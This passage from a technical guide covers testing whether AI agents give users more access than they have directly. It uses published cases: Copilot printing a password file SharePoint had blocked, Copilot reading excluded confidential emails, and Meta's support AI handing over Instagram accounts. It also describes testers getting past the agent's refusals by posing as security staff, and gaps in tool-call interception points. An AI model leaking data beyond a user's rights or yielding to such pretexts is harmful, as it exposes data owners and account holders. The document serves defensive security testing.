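The tester compares the decision to allow or refuse, the data that comes back, and the side effects. The decision is the simplest to compare, provided the tester takes it from the called system's response or log.

Data is harder, because an agent paraphrases. Comparing the two outputs word for word would flag almost every pair, so it makes more sense to compare what the user can learn. If $F_{agent}$ is the set of facts that the user can get through the agent and $F_{direct}$ the set that the user can get without it, the requirement is

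$$F_{agent} \subseteq F_{direct}$$

The comparison also covers answers that reveal information from a record without showing the record itself. For example, an employee who may not see a colleague's salary might ask the agent for the average salary in their two-person team. The agent answers £46,000. The employee earns £41,000, so they can work out that the colleague earns 2 × 46,000 − 41,000 = £51,000. A tester searching the agent's output for the colleague's salary would not find it.

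A count, a file name or an error message can also disclose information. If SharePoint's own search returns no results for "redundancies", but the agent replies that the user lacks permission to open "Redundancies Leeds.docx", the employee has learned that the company is planning redundancies in Leeds. The tester can treat "find out that the record exists" as a separate action, with its own direct attempt. The agent's reply may turn out to be harmless, because many systems show users the names of files they can't open. Other disclosures become visible only over repeated runs.

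Side effects include changed records, messages and log entries. An extra side effect is excess access if the user couldn't have caused it directly, for example when the agent posts to a mailing list that is closed to the user. A missing side effect is easier to overlook. An employee might be able to change the bank account for their wages through either a web page or the agent, with only the web page sending a warning to their old email address. The access decision and the final record are the same either way, but someone who hijacks the account could avoid the warning by using the agent. The missing warning isn't excess access, but it still belongs in the results.

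### A password file that SharePoint would not open

*Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint* (Barradell-Johns, 2025) describes a simulated attack by a team from the security company Pen Test Partners. SharePoint is Microsoft's system for storing and sharing a company's files, and its default Copilot agents answer questions about the contents of a single site. The team found a file named something like "Passwords.txt" next to an encrypted spreadsheet of extremely sensitive information. Their account had "Restricted View", which is meant to let a user view a document in the browser without downloading it. SharePoint blocked their attempts to open the file and to download it. When they asked the agent for the file's contents, it printed them, including the passwords that opened the spreadsheet.

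Office 365 for IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* argues that the real problems were a compromised account and poorly protected files, because Copilot always works as the signed-in user and can reach only data available to that account. It suggests that the site may have had a policy blocking downloads. However, part of the reply seems to concern the wrong file. It assumes that Copilot read the encrypted spreadsheet, and explains that Microsoft's search can index a workbook despite Excel's password protection. In Barradell-Johns's account, Copilot read the text file beside the spreadsheet, so weak Excel encryption doesn't explain the finding.

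The two sides disagree less about the permissions than they seem to, since Barradell-Johns accepts that SharePoint's permission model allowed the account to view the file. But Office 365 for IT Pros uses the account's rights as the baseline for the agent, while Pen Test Partners used what the browser would do. Both also use "access" to cover viewing and copying, and the case is clearer when these are treated as separate actions.

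| Action | Permission model | Browser | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| View the text | Allows | Refused | Allowed |
| Obtain a copy of the text | Refuses | Refused | Allowed |

Pen Test Partners have the better case on copying. Restricted View is meant to stop downloads, and a user can copy the text of a Copilot chat, so the agent gave the user copyable text that neither baseline provided. Anybody who can see a password on a screen can write it down, so the restriction does little to protect a short list of passwords. It would matter more for a customer database or a long contract.

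Viewing is harder to judge because the write-up doesn't mention a request for the same file through SharePoint's API under the same login. If the API had returned the text, the browser's refusal would look like a quirk of the interface, and the agent's access to the text would match the user's. If the API had refused for lack of permission, the agent would have had more access to the text than the user. A tester with only the published evidence should record the viewing result as unresolved. The general assurance that Copilot works as the signed-in user can't settle it, because that is the claim under test.

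In a lab, the team also compared side effects by reading one file through an agent and viewing another directly. SharePoint listed the direct view in the file's details but showed no recent view for the file the agent had read. Colleagues who check that list would therefore not see that the agent had read the file, although administrators have separate tools that track which files agents use. A tester who reports that "the access was logged" should say which log recorded it.

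Barradell-Johns adds that the agents sometimes refused requests that looked malicious. The team got around this by posing as security staff checking a site for leftover passwords. Testers shouldn't count these refusals as access decisions, because rewording the request can reverse them.

### Emails that the user could read and Copilot could not

Some rules apply only to the agent. In Microsoft 365, a company can label an email "Confidential" and write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule about where sensitive information may go, that stops Copilot from processing items with that label. The employee can still open the email. A company might want this because it doesn't trust what happens to text once an AI service has it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had recently banned AI tools on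 workers' devices over concerns about data sent to the cloud.

In January 2026, this exclusion failed for two folders, Sent Items and Drafts. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported the problem on 21 January. In its advisory of 3 February (CW1226324), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in those folders. A fix was rolling out by 10 February.

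A test against the user's rights alone would have passed. An employee opens an email in their own Sent Items folder, and the system allows it. The employee asks Copilot to summarize the email, and Copilot does so. The paths agree and there is no excess access, but Copilot has processed an email that the company had told it to leave alone. The requirement therefore needs a second condition:

$$\text{Agent}(u,a,o,s) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Direct}(u,a,o,s) \,\land\, \text{Permitted}_{agent}(u,a,o,s)$$

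The new term is false whenever a rule bars the agent from the action, even if the user is allowed to take it. Trying the action directly as the user can't reveal the term's value, so the *oracle*, the source that tells the tester the right outcome, has to be the written policy. Reporting these failures separately from excess access is useful because they need a different fix. Limiting Copilot's credentials to the user's rights would have changed nothing in this case.

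The choice of test items matters as much as the rule. Other folders seemed unaffected, so a tester who put one labelled email in the Inbox would have seen the policy work. Office 365 for IT Pros remarked that Sent Items was an easy place to check because confidential messages naturally end up there. TechRadar presumed that Copilot could also read incoming messages in the affected threads. If so, the test set should include an unlabelled reply that quotes a labelled message, along with documents and drafts.

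After the fix reached its systems, Office 365 for IT Pros sent a labelled message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot answered that it could find an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. Copilot must have found the message in some form to mention it, so whether the answer breaks the rule depends on how strictly the company reads "excluded from processing". The answer told the sender nothing new, but it would reveal the message's existence to somebody with no access to it.

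### Account recovery and a support worker's judgment

The direct path may also include a person. Stack Overflow argues that a support worker would have noticed a stranger rerouting a celebrity's recovery email and stopped the Instagram attack. On this view, much of what keeps systems safe is not software, and the safeguard disappears when an agent replaces the worker. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) likewise states that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity, but cites no source. If they are right, the check that would have stopped the attack was in neither the API nor the policy engine.

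Meta (2026) launched the assistant in March to help with account problems such as updating a password. In its later letter to Nebraska, Meta promised to repair the failed address check before relaunching the tool. So there was a rule, and the code failed to apply it. Lost human judgment is a plausible account of what happens at many support desks, but Meta doesn't mention it in the letter.

It isn't clear that most users had been dealing with a person. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog's description of weeks spent going back and forth with "an automated ticketing system". 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that people who had lost their accounts complained that they couldn't escalate the problem to a human. Roughly 34,000 accounts were affected, according to internal Meta documents cited in The Star's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts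 were attacked* (2026). Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) adds that about 20,000 of those were compromised, which is consistent with the figure in Maine's register.

Meta did have one recovery path that ran through people, but its history suggests that such a path is a poor baseline. Staff could help friends, relatives and public figures through an internal system called "Oops". According to Techzine, they entered the email address to link to the account and answered questions about the request, which a Meta team then processed. SecurityInfoWatch's *WSJ report* (2022) relays the Wall Street Journal's finding that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over improper account takeovers, some of them allegedly for bribes. Fox Business' *Meta fires several employees, security guards for 'hijacking user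 accounts'* reports that contract security guards received access to Oops as part of their induction.

If the baseline had been "whatever the staff path allows", a reset obtained with a bribe would have counted as access the user already had. Honest staff make mistakes, and Ian Goldin, a threat researcher whom Krebs on Security interviewed, pointed out that attackers can trick human support workers into giving up accounts too. With that baseline, the value of Direct would depend on which support worker handled the ticket.

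The better baseline is the rule the staff were supposed to apply, and somebody may have to write it first. Stack Overflow suggests asking, before connecting an agent, what the person in the loop used to check. A tester can find out by sitting with the support team and reading tickets they refused. The process owner can then turn the team's reasons into rules, such as requiring proof of control over the old address before adding a new one. Some reasons won't reduce to a rule, as a worker may say only that the request "felt wrong". For those actions, the owner might keep a human approval step, and the test then passes only if the agent hands the request over and changes nothing.

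### Writing the baseline down before testing

The SharePoint case shows how easily someone could pick a baseline to suit the result after running a test. Agreeing on a written entry for each test in advance prevents this. The examples below use the password file.

1. Name the user, the action, the object and the system state. Separate actions that the policy treats differently: "view the text of Passwords.txt" and "obtain a copy of it" need two entries.
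2. List the effects of the tool call and the direct action that has the same effects. If there isn't one, list the steps in the order in which the user would have to take them.
3. Choose where to run the direct attempt, normally the API under the user's login, and confirm that the client has the scopes it needs. Plan to record the browser's result and the permission model's answer next to it.
4. Add any rule that binds only the agent, such as a label that excludes the file from Copilot, and any check that staff used to make. Note who confirmed each one.
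5. State the expected decision, what the user may learn (including whether the file exists) and the expected side effects. For the password file, these would include an entry in the list of recent views.
6. Decide which source prevails if the browser, the API and the permission model disagree, and name the person who will rule on cases that this doesn't settle.
7. Date the entry and have the owner of the data approve it before the first attempt. If someone changes it later, keep the old version and the reason for the change.

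## Running the same action both ways

Once each test has an approved baseline, the tester can run the action by both paths and compare the results. This is a form of *differential testing*, which means giving two systems the same input and examining every difference between their outputs. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer company DIGITAL used it on C compilers, which translate C code into a form a machine can run.

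Working out what a randomly generated 500-line program should print is very hard, and McKeeman called judging such results the "ugliest problem in testing". The DIGITAL team avoided having to work out the right answer by giving each generated program to several compilers. If one result differed from the others, they had found a possible bug.

A difference between two compilers' results was only a possible bug, because the C standard leaves some behaviour open and both results can be correct. For each difference, the team generated the program again with a check around every arithmetic operation, and discarded it if a check showed that the program had broken the standard's rules. Another tool then shortened the program by repeatedly removing a piece, rerunning the test and keeping the change if the problem remained. This could take 10,000 compilations, but it typically cut a program from 500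 or 600 lines to a few.

Random text is poor input for testing a compiler, because the compiler rejects it almost immediately and most of its code never runs. Parity checks have a similar weakness. If a request contains a malformed staff number, both paths will reject it before checking the user's rights, and the tester will record a match that doesn't show whether the agent has more access than the user.

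*Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes a later use at Google, where engineers run two versions of a program on the same input. When testers compare compilers or program versions, any of them may be wrong, and McKeeman suggested presuming that the majority of compilers was right. A parity check compares only two paths, so there is no majority, and the tester takes the direct path as the reference.

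### Alice, Bob and 4,838 mobile apps

*AuthScope* (Zuo, Zhao and Lin, 2017) applied differential testing to authorization. The tool logs in to a mobile app as two test users, Alice and Bob, and records the requests the app sends to its server. It compares the two users' requests to find the fields that differ, then sends one of Alice's requests with a single field changed to Bob's value. If the server returns the response Bob received earlier, Alice can read Bob's data.

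In one app for pet owners, Alice's user number was 21690 and Bob's was 21691. Each request also carried a long random token that the server had issued to that user. AuthScope sent a request with Alice's token and Bob's number, and the server returned Bob's private notifications. The server never checked that the token belonged to the user whose number was in the request. AuthScope substitutes only values that an attacker could guess or look up, such as nearby numbers, email addresses and Facebook IDs. It doesn't substitute tokens, because a request with Bob's token should return Bob's data.

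The researchers ran AuthScope on 4,838 popular Android apps that supported Facebook login, which took 562 hours. The tool changed 57,736 fields and found 2,976 server interfaces that gave Alice the same response as Bob. Of these, 2,379 (80 percent) served public information, such as news articles, which AuthScope identified by running each app again without logging in. The remaining 597 interfaces were vulnerable. They served 306 apps, which had up to 61 million installations in total. One of these, a second-hand trading app, gave Alice a hashed copy of Bob's password.

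Without the logged-out run, four in five alarms would have been false. To filter out timestamps and other values that change with every message, the tool also ran the app as Alice twice and ignored any field that differed between the two runs.

*A Survey of Prevent and Detect Access Control Vulnerabilities* (Zhong, 2023) lists AuthScope as the representative work in automated testing and rates such testing high in accuracy but low in coverage. AuthScope could detect unauthorized reading but not unauthorized changes. Its test users, Alice and Bob, had the same kind of account, so it looked for what Zhong calls horizontal flaws, in which a user reaches the data of someone with the same role. An agent's service account can also cause vertical flaws, in which an ordinary user reaches data meant for an administrator. A parity check therefore needs users with different rights.

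*AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) describes a more recent tool that also compares a suspected leak with what the data's true owner receives. Barach tested it on an artificial recruitment service with planted faults and on a hardened version of that service. It found every planted fault and raised no false alarms on the hardened version. Results from an artificial service can't show how accurate the tool would be elsewhere, but a trial like this takes little effort and shows whether a test can detect anything at all.

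### The procedure

AuthScope keeps the path the same and changes whose data the request asks for, whereas a parity check changes only the path.

1. Create test users who differ by one right at a time. Start with an ordinary employee, and give each further user the same rights plus one, such as reading all salaries. If the agent path then treats two users differently, the tester knows which right to look at. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle permissions, pairs its cases in the same way: a user with the necessary right makes a request, and a user without it makes the same request.
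2. Plant a *canary record* in each object. This is a record with a unique value, so that the value's appearance in an output proves that something read the record. A salary of £40,000 could have come from anywhere, but £41,873.29 almost certainly came from the planted record. Check that a user who is entitled to the record can fetch it.
3. List the combinations of user, tool, action and object, with the baseline entry for each. A tool that can both read and change a record needs separate entries for the two actions.
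4. Reset the system to the same state before each attempt, including between the two attempts in a pair. If the direct attempt deletes a record and nobody restores it, the agent path will fail because there is nothing left to delete. Note anything that the reset doesn't cover, such as logins that a tool's server keeps in memory.
5. Make the direct attempt as the user and save the whole response. For a change, write a new random value each time, so that the tester can trace it to this attempt.
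6. Reset again, and send the equivalent call to the tool without the model. The call should go through the same software that would pass on a call from the model, in a session where the test user has signed in, so that it picks up the usual credentials. A call from the tester's own terminal with an administrator's key would test the wrong credential.
7. Record the result at both the enforcement point and the resource. The log at the enforcement point should show which account made the call and what the decision was. The database or file system shows what the call read or changed.
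8. Compare the two results, and assign the pair to one of the four outcomes or mark it as inconclusive.
9. Repeat every difference with new canary values. Then shorten the test, as McKeeman's team did, by removing arguments and earlier steps until the difference disappears. The shortest version that still shows the difference is much easier to explain to a developer.

Step 7 includes checking the resource because the response alone can mislead a tester. *BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. When a user without the necessary rights deleted an account in an employee management system, the server redirected the browser without any clear sign of success. A WordPress shop plugin reported success for an update to a nonexistent account, although it had changed nothing.

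The testing tool BACFuzz records the database queries that a web application runs. It gives each request an identifier, finds the queries that the request produced, and searches them for the value it sent. On 20 web applications, it found 16 of 17 known flaws and 26 new ones. The method covers only queries that change data, so it can't tell whether someone has read a salary they shouldn't see. Canary records can be used to detect that kind of access.

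### Leaving the model out of the first pass

If the tester asks for the salary table and the model replies that salaries are confidential, that reply isn't an access decision, just as the SharePoint agent's refusals weren't. The payroll account might still have returned the whole table if the model had called the tool. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a study of software that runs agents' tool calls, notes that in its tests a live model might never attempt the action that an attacker had planted instructions for. A test that depends on the model can therefore pass because the model never attempted the action.

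The model may also choose a different tool or record from one run to the next. If a difference appears on Monday and not on Tuesday, a developer may have fixed the fault, or the model may only have made another choice. Without the model, the tester can send an identical call as often as necessary, and hundreds of pairs cost very little to run. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* argues that a security check should examine the operation that would run, the authenticated caller and the resource, regardless of why the model requested the operation. The tester can hold all three fixed in a direct call to the tool.

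If a tool lets the model fill in the user's identity, the tester should send each call twice, once with the signed-in user's ID and once with a colleague's. Tests with the model have to follow, because this first pass runs without it and can't find information the model retains from an earlier conversation or a sequence of calls the tester didn't think to list.

### An invented example with 480 pairs

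In this invented example, a company tests its HR agent with five users, 12 tools and 8 objects. Each tool performs one action and accepts any object, so there are 5 × 12 × 8 = 480 pairs. Ana is an ordinary employee. The others have her rights plus one more: Ben can read performance reviews, Cara can edit her own team's records, Dev can read all salaries, and Ella can approve leave.

| | Agent path allows | Agent path refuses | Total |
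|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path allows | 156 | 24 | 180 |
| Direct path refuses | 9 | 291 | 300 |
| Total | 165 | 315 | 480 |

The nine pairs in the lower-left cell show excess access. Only an action that the direct path refuses can reveal excess access, so the rate is

$$\text{excess rate} = \frac{9}{300} = 3\%$$

Dividing by all 480 pairs would give 1.9 percent, but the tester could then lower the rate by adding actions that everyone is allowed to perform. Adding 500 pairs for reading the office phone list would reduce it to 9 in 980, or 0.9 percent, although the agent had the same faults. Even the 3 percent isn't the probability that a real request will go wrong, because the tester chose the pairs and employees may make some requests far more often than others.

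Sorting the nine pairs by tool suggests three causes. Four of the pairs come from the reporting tool, which exported the salary table for Ana, Ben, Cara and Ella, although only Dev is allowed to read it. The database log shows the same service account for all four exports. The tool probably attaches that account's credential to every request without checking the user. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes this fault and a remedy. The gateway identifies the user from the session and attaches the credential only if that user is allowed to act through the service account.

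Three more pairs involve the document tool and the file of performance reviews, which only Ben may read. The tests ran in the order Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev, Ella. The tool refused Ana but gave the file to Cara, Dev and Ella, which suggests that its server had kept Ben's authorization and reused it for everyone after him. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of MCP servers, found that they often store authorization this way because they can't rely on other software to identify the caller.

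The reset had restored the database but not the server's memory. If the tester restarts the server and repeats only Cara's request, the tool will refuse it, and the tester may dismiss a real fault as a fluke. When a difference disappears after a full restart, the tester should repeat the requests in their original order.

The other two pairs come from Cara's use of the record editor. The web page lets her edit only her own team's records. The tool checks that she may edit records but not which ones, so she can use it to change two records that belong to other teams. The pet owners' app had much the same flaw, but it let the user read other people's data rather than change it.

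The 24 pairs in the upper-right cell aren't excess access, but they can still affect the rate. Ten come from a notes tool that opens a note only for its owner, while the web page also opens notes that a colleague has shared. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* gives almost the same example of a check that rejects legitimate users. The other 14 are all the calendar pairs that the direct path allowed, because the calendar tool has lost its connection and fails every time.

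The calendar tool has 5 × 8 = 40 pairs, so the direct path refused the other 26. Those 26 look like correct refusals in the table, but they came from a broken tool. The tester should mark them as inconclusive and repair the tool before testing it again. Until then, the rate is 9 in 274, or 3.3 percent. The correction is small here, but if the reporting tool had been broken instead, the test would have missed four of the nine cases.

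### False alarms and missed faults

Most misleading results leave some sign in the logs or disappear under the right repeat.

| What happened | Likely mistake | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The response contains a timestamp or a request number | False alarm | Two direct attempts by the same user differ in the same place |
| The agent path reached a rate limit | Missed fault | Error 429 ("too many requests"), often late in the run and for users with every right |
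| A permission change reached one path before the other | False alarm, or a real but temporary fault | The difference disappears after a wait |
| A timeout, expired token or broken connection looked like a refusal | Missed fault | The same call fails for a user who has the right, or the log contains no decision |
| The tool returned a refusal after the write took effect | Missed fault | The new value is in the database |
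| The tool reported success but changed nothing | False alarm | The database still has the old value |
| The information was public | False alarm | Someone who hasn't logged in can get it |
| An earlier test created an object or granted a right | False alarm | The difference disappears after a full reset |

A tool can easily change data and then return a refusal by accident. For example, a tool might save an employee's new address and then read the record back to confirm it. If the user isn't allowed to read the record, the tool returns "access denied" even though the address has already changed. A tester who checks only the response will mistakenly record that the tool correctly refused the action.

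Delayed updates need more care than the other false alarms. If an administrator withdraws Dev's right to read salaries, the direct path may refuse him at once while the agent path keeps working for ten minutes. The difference disappears if the tester waits, but Dev still had excess access through the agent for those ten minutes, so the tester should record how long the difference lasted.

Repeating a test doesn't always expose a false alarm. In an online shop, the testing tool BACFuzz sent the value 0 and found a 0 in an unrelated query that deleted old shopping carts. It repeated the test with the value 1, and the same query also happened to contain a 1. A long random value would have prevented both matches. On a discussion forum, BACFuzz's own requests created a new topic that the user was allowed to edit. The tool reported a flaw because it was using a list of permitted topics made before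 the new one existed. Large applications also keep tables of the requests they receive, including unauthorized ones. A search of every query will therefore find the test value even when the application has refused the action, so Dharmaadi and colleagues excluded these tables.

BACFuzz missed only one known flaw, which was in PrestaShop, a program for running online shops. BACFuzz sent a request to disable a module by name, but PrestaShop used the module's number, 64, in its query. When BACFuzz searched the queries for the name, it found nothing, even though the module had been disabled. Checking the module's status would have caught the flaw, which is a good reason to inspect the object itself as well as the queries.

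### One policy at four interception points

The closest published study to a large paired test of agents' tool calls appeared in November 2026. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, examined Oathpost, a program that checks tool calls against a company's policy before they run. The check can take place at any of four interception points:

- a wrapper around each tool in the agent's own code, supplied by a software development kit (SDK)
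- a gateway in front of an MCP server
- a proxy that the agent's network traffic passes through
- a hook, which is a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call.

All four enforcement points query the same decision service, so the same call should get the same answer at each one. The study compares them, using the SDK wrapper as the baseline, and doesn't include a path where a user acts directly. But the comparison involves the same problem of deciding whether two routes treat an action alike.

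Shaw used 186 test cases that came with Oathpost and generated another 1,360 with awkward inputs, such as enormous numbers, look-alike characters and unusual spellings of network addresses. The decision service could evaluate 1,540 of the 1,546. For each case, the test recorded the exact request the interception point sent to the service, whether a stand-in for the tool ran, and what appeared in the audit log. Shaw ran the full set three times, with identical outcomes.

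| Interception point | Same result as the SDK | Different result | Could not carry the case | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP gateway | 345 | 0 | 1,195 | 0 |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 367 | 0 |
| Coding agent's hook | 347 | 0 | 1,188 | 5 |

The results matched in all 1,865 comparisons. Outside these comparisons, the only disagreements were the five cases in which the hook never consulted the decision service. In each of the five, a tool's limit on the number of search results was an integer of 2<sup>53</sup> or more, or a negative integer of similar size. The policy allowed a limit of no more than 100, and the other three interception points denied the call and recorded the denial.

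The hook's code measured the size of each input by writing it out with a library that accepts only integers between −(2<sup>53</sup> − 1) and 2<sup>53</sup> − 1. When the library returned an error, the code treated the input as too large and stopped. If the session was set to refuse calls when no decision was available, the hook refused the call, but for the wrong reason and without a record. In the default setting, it returned no verdict and only added one to a count of missing records. The coding agent's own permission settings would then determine whether the call ran. Shaw tested this part with a mock decision service and no real coding agent, so the study doesn't show a forbidden call running.

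In the stricter setting, a tester who compared only responses would see two refusals and record a match. The missing log entry indicates that nothing had checked the policy. None of the 186 original cases contained such a large integer, which is a good reason to include some generated arguments in a parity check.

The perfect score in the other comparisons leaves out many cases. The MCP gateway couldn't carry 1,195 of the 1,540 cases, usually because the test set-up gave it no way to specify a network destination, and Shaw counted these separately rather than as agreements. This matters in practice because a company may write a rule that allows calls only to approved destinations and then use a gateway that doesn't report the destination. The decision service then marks the rule "not applicable" and allows the call. The SDK, the gateway and the hook all gave this result, so they agreed even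 though none of them was enforcing the rule.

Shaw also broke the interception points on purpose to see what the tests would catch. One fault removed a tool's arguments from the request to the decision service. This changed the result in 120 of 217 cases. In the other 97, the fault was visible only in the recorded request. Such a fault could go unnoticed until someone wrote a rule that depended on one of the missing arguments.

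Another change deleted the field that records on whose authority a call is made. The original 186 cases didn't detect this in the gateway or the proxy, because every case that used the field also involved delegation from one party to another, which the tests couldn't send there. Some of the generated cases did detect it. Shaw built the system, wrote the tests and chose the faults, so other products may have gaps that this study wouldn't reveal. But a parity check can easily look for this gap by sending the same call as two different users and confirming that the recorded requests name different people.

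## Checks for agent actions that have no direct equivalent

In the invented company, Cara asks the HR agent whether she should accept an engineer who has applied to join her team. The agent searches several hundred project reports, emails and meeting notes, then recommends "approve" and gives its reasons. No web page offers anything similar. The tester can split the job into steps and confirm that Cara could open every document in the search log, but the log may omit a cached summary or an index that someone built under an administrator's account. The tester also has no correct answer to compare the recommendation with, because nobody knows what it should have been.

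*Metamorphic testing* avoids this problem by comparing several answers. The tester changes the input in a known way and applies a *metamorphic relation*, a rule about how the output must then change or stay the same. For example, it may be impractical to check that a program has found the shortest route from *a* to *b* on a large map. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from *b* to *a* must have the same length, so the program has a fault if it gives two different lengths. Matching lengths don't prove that the program is correct, since a program that answered "7 kilometres" to every question would also pass.

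### Relations for web security

*Metamorphic Security Testing for Web Systems* (Mai, Pastore and colleagues, 2019) uses such relations to look for security faults in websites. This testing also lacks an oracle, because a large website rarely has a complete list of which users may open which pages. The tool logs in as several test users, follows the links each one sees, and records the requests. It then repeats the requests with changes an attacker might make.

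The relation for access control swaps the user. Let $f(u,p)$ be the response when user *u* requests page *p*. Then

$$\neg\text{Offered}(u_2,p)\,\land\,\neg\text{Supervises}(u_2,u_1)\,\land\,\neg\text{Error}(f(u_1,p))\;\Rightarrow\;f(u_2,p)\neq f(u_1,p)$$

If the first user can open a page and the website never offers the second user a link to it, the two should get different responses when they request it. This relation excludes supervisors, who may see everything their staff can see, and pages that return an error to the first user. In a simplified example, the user "tester" has a link that starts a worker machine and the user "devel" does not. The tool requests the link's address as devel and gets the same page that tester got, which violates the relation.

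An engineer writes each relation in a small language that the tool translates into Java. *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security* (Bayati Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) later expanded the catalogue. The researchers noticed that every relation in it had the same structure, in which the tool goes through the recorded actions, checks the preconditions, makes an altered copy of the input and compares the outputs. Only 8 of the 76 relations switch to another user. Most of the others alter what the user sends, such as a file path or a session cookie.

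Both teams tested Jenkins, which builds and tests software automatically. The 2019 study also covered a commercial healthcare website, and the 2022 study covered Joomla, a program for managing website content.

| | Mai and colleagues | Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relations in the catalogue | 22 | 76 |
| Targeted vulnerabilities found | 10 of 12 | 12 of 14 |
| Found without hand-written scripts | 7 of 12 | 9 of 14 |
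| False alarms, as a share of altered inputs | 0.5% | 0.13% to 0.19% |

The detection rates overstate the tool's performance. In 2019, the two systems had about 30 known vulnerabilities between them. The 12 targets were the ones that the relations could address, so the tool found roughly a third of the total. In 2022, four of the 14 targets were faults that the tool itself had discovered. Without those four, it found 8 of 10.

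The false alarm rates are low partly because the tool generated so many inputs. In 2022 it raised more than 100 false alarms while finding 12 vulnerabilities. Most arose because the automated browsing had missed links that some users had, so the relation treated those pages as off limits to them. One relation had a much higher rate than the rest, with 5 false alarms in 32 inputs, mainly because actions from the first run were still in progress when the second began. An agent that starts background jobs could cause false alarms in the same way.

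The web tools treat two pages as equal if turning one into the other takes few edits. An agent words its answer differently each time, so a tester has to compare what the answers contain. In the relations below, *F* is the set of facts and objects that the user obtains from a request. The tester can determine *F* from canary values and the logs of the systems the agent called. Because a model may leave something out by chance, the tester should run each version of a request several times and pool the results.

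### Removing a right must not widen the result

If *R* is a user's set of rights and *R′* is a smaller set, the user must not gain anything when the rights shrink from *R* to *R′*:

$$R' \subseteq R \;\Rightarrow\; F(R') \subseteq F(R)$$

The tester asks the agent a question as Dev, removes one of his access rights, waits for the change to reach every system, and asks again in a new session. Removing a right should not add anything to the answer, so the test fails if anything appears only in the second one.

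A search tool could have a fault where it filters documents by the user's groups but skips the filter when the user has no groups. Suppose Dev belongs only to "Payroll" and sees payroll documents. Once the tester removes him from that group, the agent searches the whole company's files. The tester should remove a right that only grants access, because taking someone out of a group such as "Contractors" may lift a restriction and legitimately let them see more.

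An agent that ignores rights passes this relation, since its results are the same before and after a right is removed. The tester therefore needs a canary record that the user can read only with that right. The record's value should appear in the agent's results before the removal and disappear afterwards.

The successful attempt before the removal matters as much as the refusal after it, because an action may fail for reasons unrelated to permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests of guardrails, which review an agent's action before it runs. The researchers kept each operation fixed and changed only the evidence of permission, so that half of the 160 test cases were authorized and half forbidden. When Qwen3.5-9B had to give a structured explanation with its decision, it let no forbidden operation through, but it correctly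 denied only 22 of the 80. The other 58 stopped because the software couldn't read the model's output, and the same set-up let through only 10 of the 80 authorized operations. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, 71 authorized operations went through and still no forbidden ones.

### Swapping the user must change the result as the users' rights differ

Two users who send the same request should get different results wherever their rights differ. The tester plants a canary value *c* that Dev may read and Ana may not, and has both ask for a summary of pay in the department. The expected result is

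$$c \in F(\text{Dev}) \quad\text{and}\quad c \notin F(\text{Ana})$$

If the value appears in Ana's answer, she has excess access. If it is missing from both Ana's and Dev's answers, the agent may have left it out of the summary, so its absence from Ana's answer is weak evidence that her access is properly limited. Because the tester set the users' rights, this version doesn't have to infer them from missing links the way the web relation does.

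Each user should also ask first in some runs and second in others, because some systems save answers to avoid running the model again. If the system looks up saved answers by the text of the question alone, Ana will receive Dev's summary only if she asks after him. Questions need a name in place of "my", because "show my pay" refers to a different record for each user.

### Rewording the request must not unlock a refused object

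*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a rewording relation for a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym that carries the same sentiment shouldn't change the label. A similar relation applies to access. If the agent path refuses access to an object for lack of permission, rewording the request must not obtain it.

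The tester rewords a refused request in perhaps 20 ways, keeping every name, number and file name the same, and runs each version in a new session. The tester should then compare what the tools read or changed each time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies this idea to agents' reliability by testing whether two descriptions of one task lead to the same final state, such as a booked meeting, whatever the agent does or writes along the way.

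This relation fails when the refusal came from the model's judgment and no enforcement point backs it up. The SharePoint agent that gave way to testers posing as security staff had this weakness. When two wordings get different responses, the tester should look up the user's rights before reporting excess access, because the user may have been entitled to the object and the model may have refused out of caution.

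Repeating the original wording as a control shows how much the results vary even when the wording stays the same. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran this control on five defences, which are programs that allow or refuse an agent's tool calls. All five rely on a language model at some stage. Resending the same task descriptions changed 2 to 9 percent of decisions, depending on the defence, and sending reworded descriptions changed 4 to 8 percent. Without the control, a tester would have attributed changes that were mostly noise to the rewording.

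### Adding an unrelated tool must not widen access to existing objects

Let *T* be the agent's tools, *O* the objects that already exist, and *t* a new tool that has no business with any of them. Then

$$F(T \cup \{t\}) \cap O \;\subseteq\; F(T)$$

The tester runs a set of requests, including some for objects the user can't read, then installs a currency converter and runs the same requests again. The logs should show no access to any existing object that was inaccessible before the installation.

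Tymshare's compiler would have failed this test when it gained its statistics feature. An agent can fail the same way if the converter's installer saves a powerful token where other tools look for their credentials, or if the agent requests one broader token for all its tools.

A tool that runs code or opens any web address doesn't count as unrelated, because it can reach existing objects by itself. Adding a tool may also change which actions the model chooses, because the tool's description becomes part of the model's input. If a new object appears in the log, the tester can remove the converter and call the old tool directly for that object. If the call succeeds, the agent could already reach the object without the converter, and the model just hadn't called the old tool for it.

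### Deleting a record the user cannot read must not change the answer

If *D* is the stored data and *d* is a record that the user can't read, removing it should make no difference to that user:

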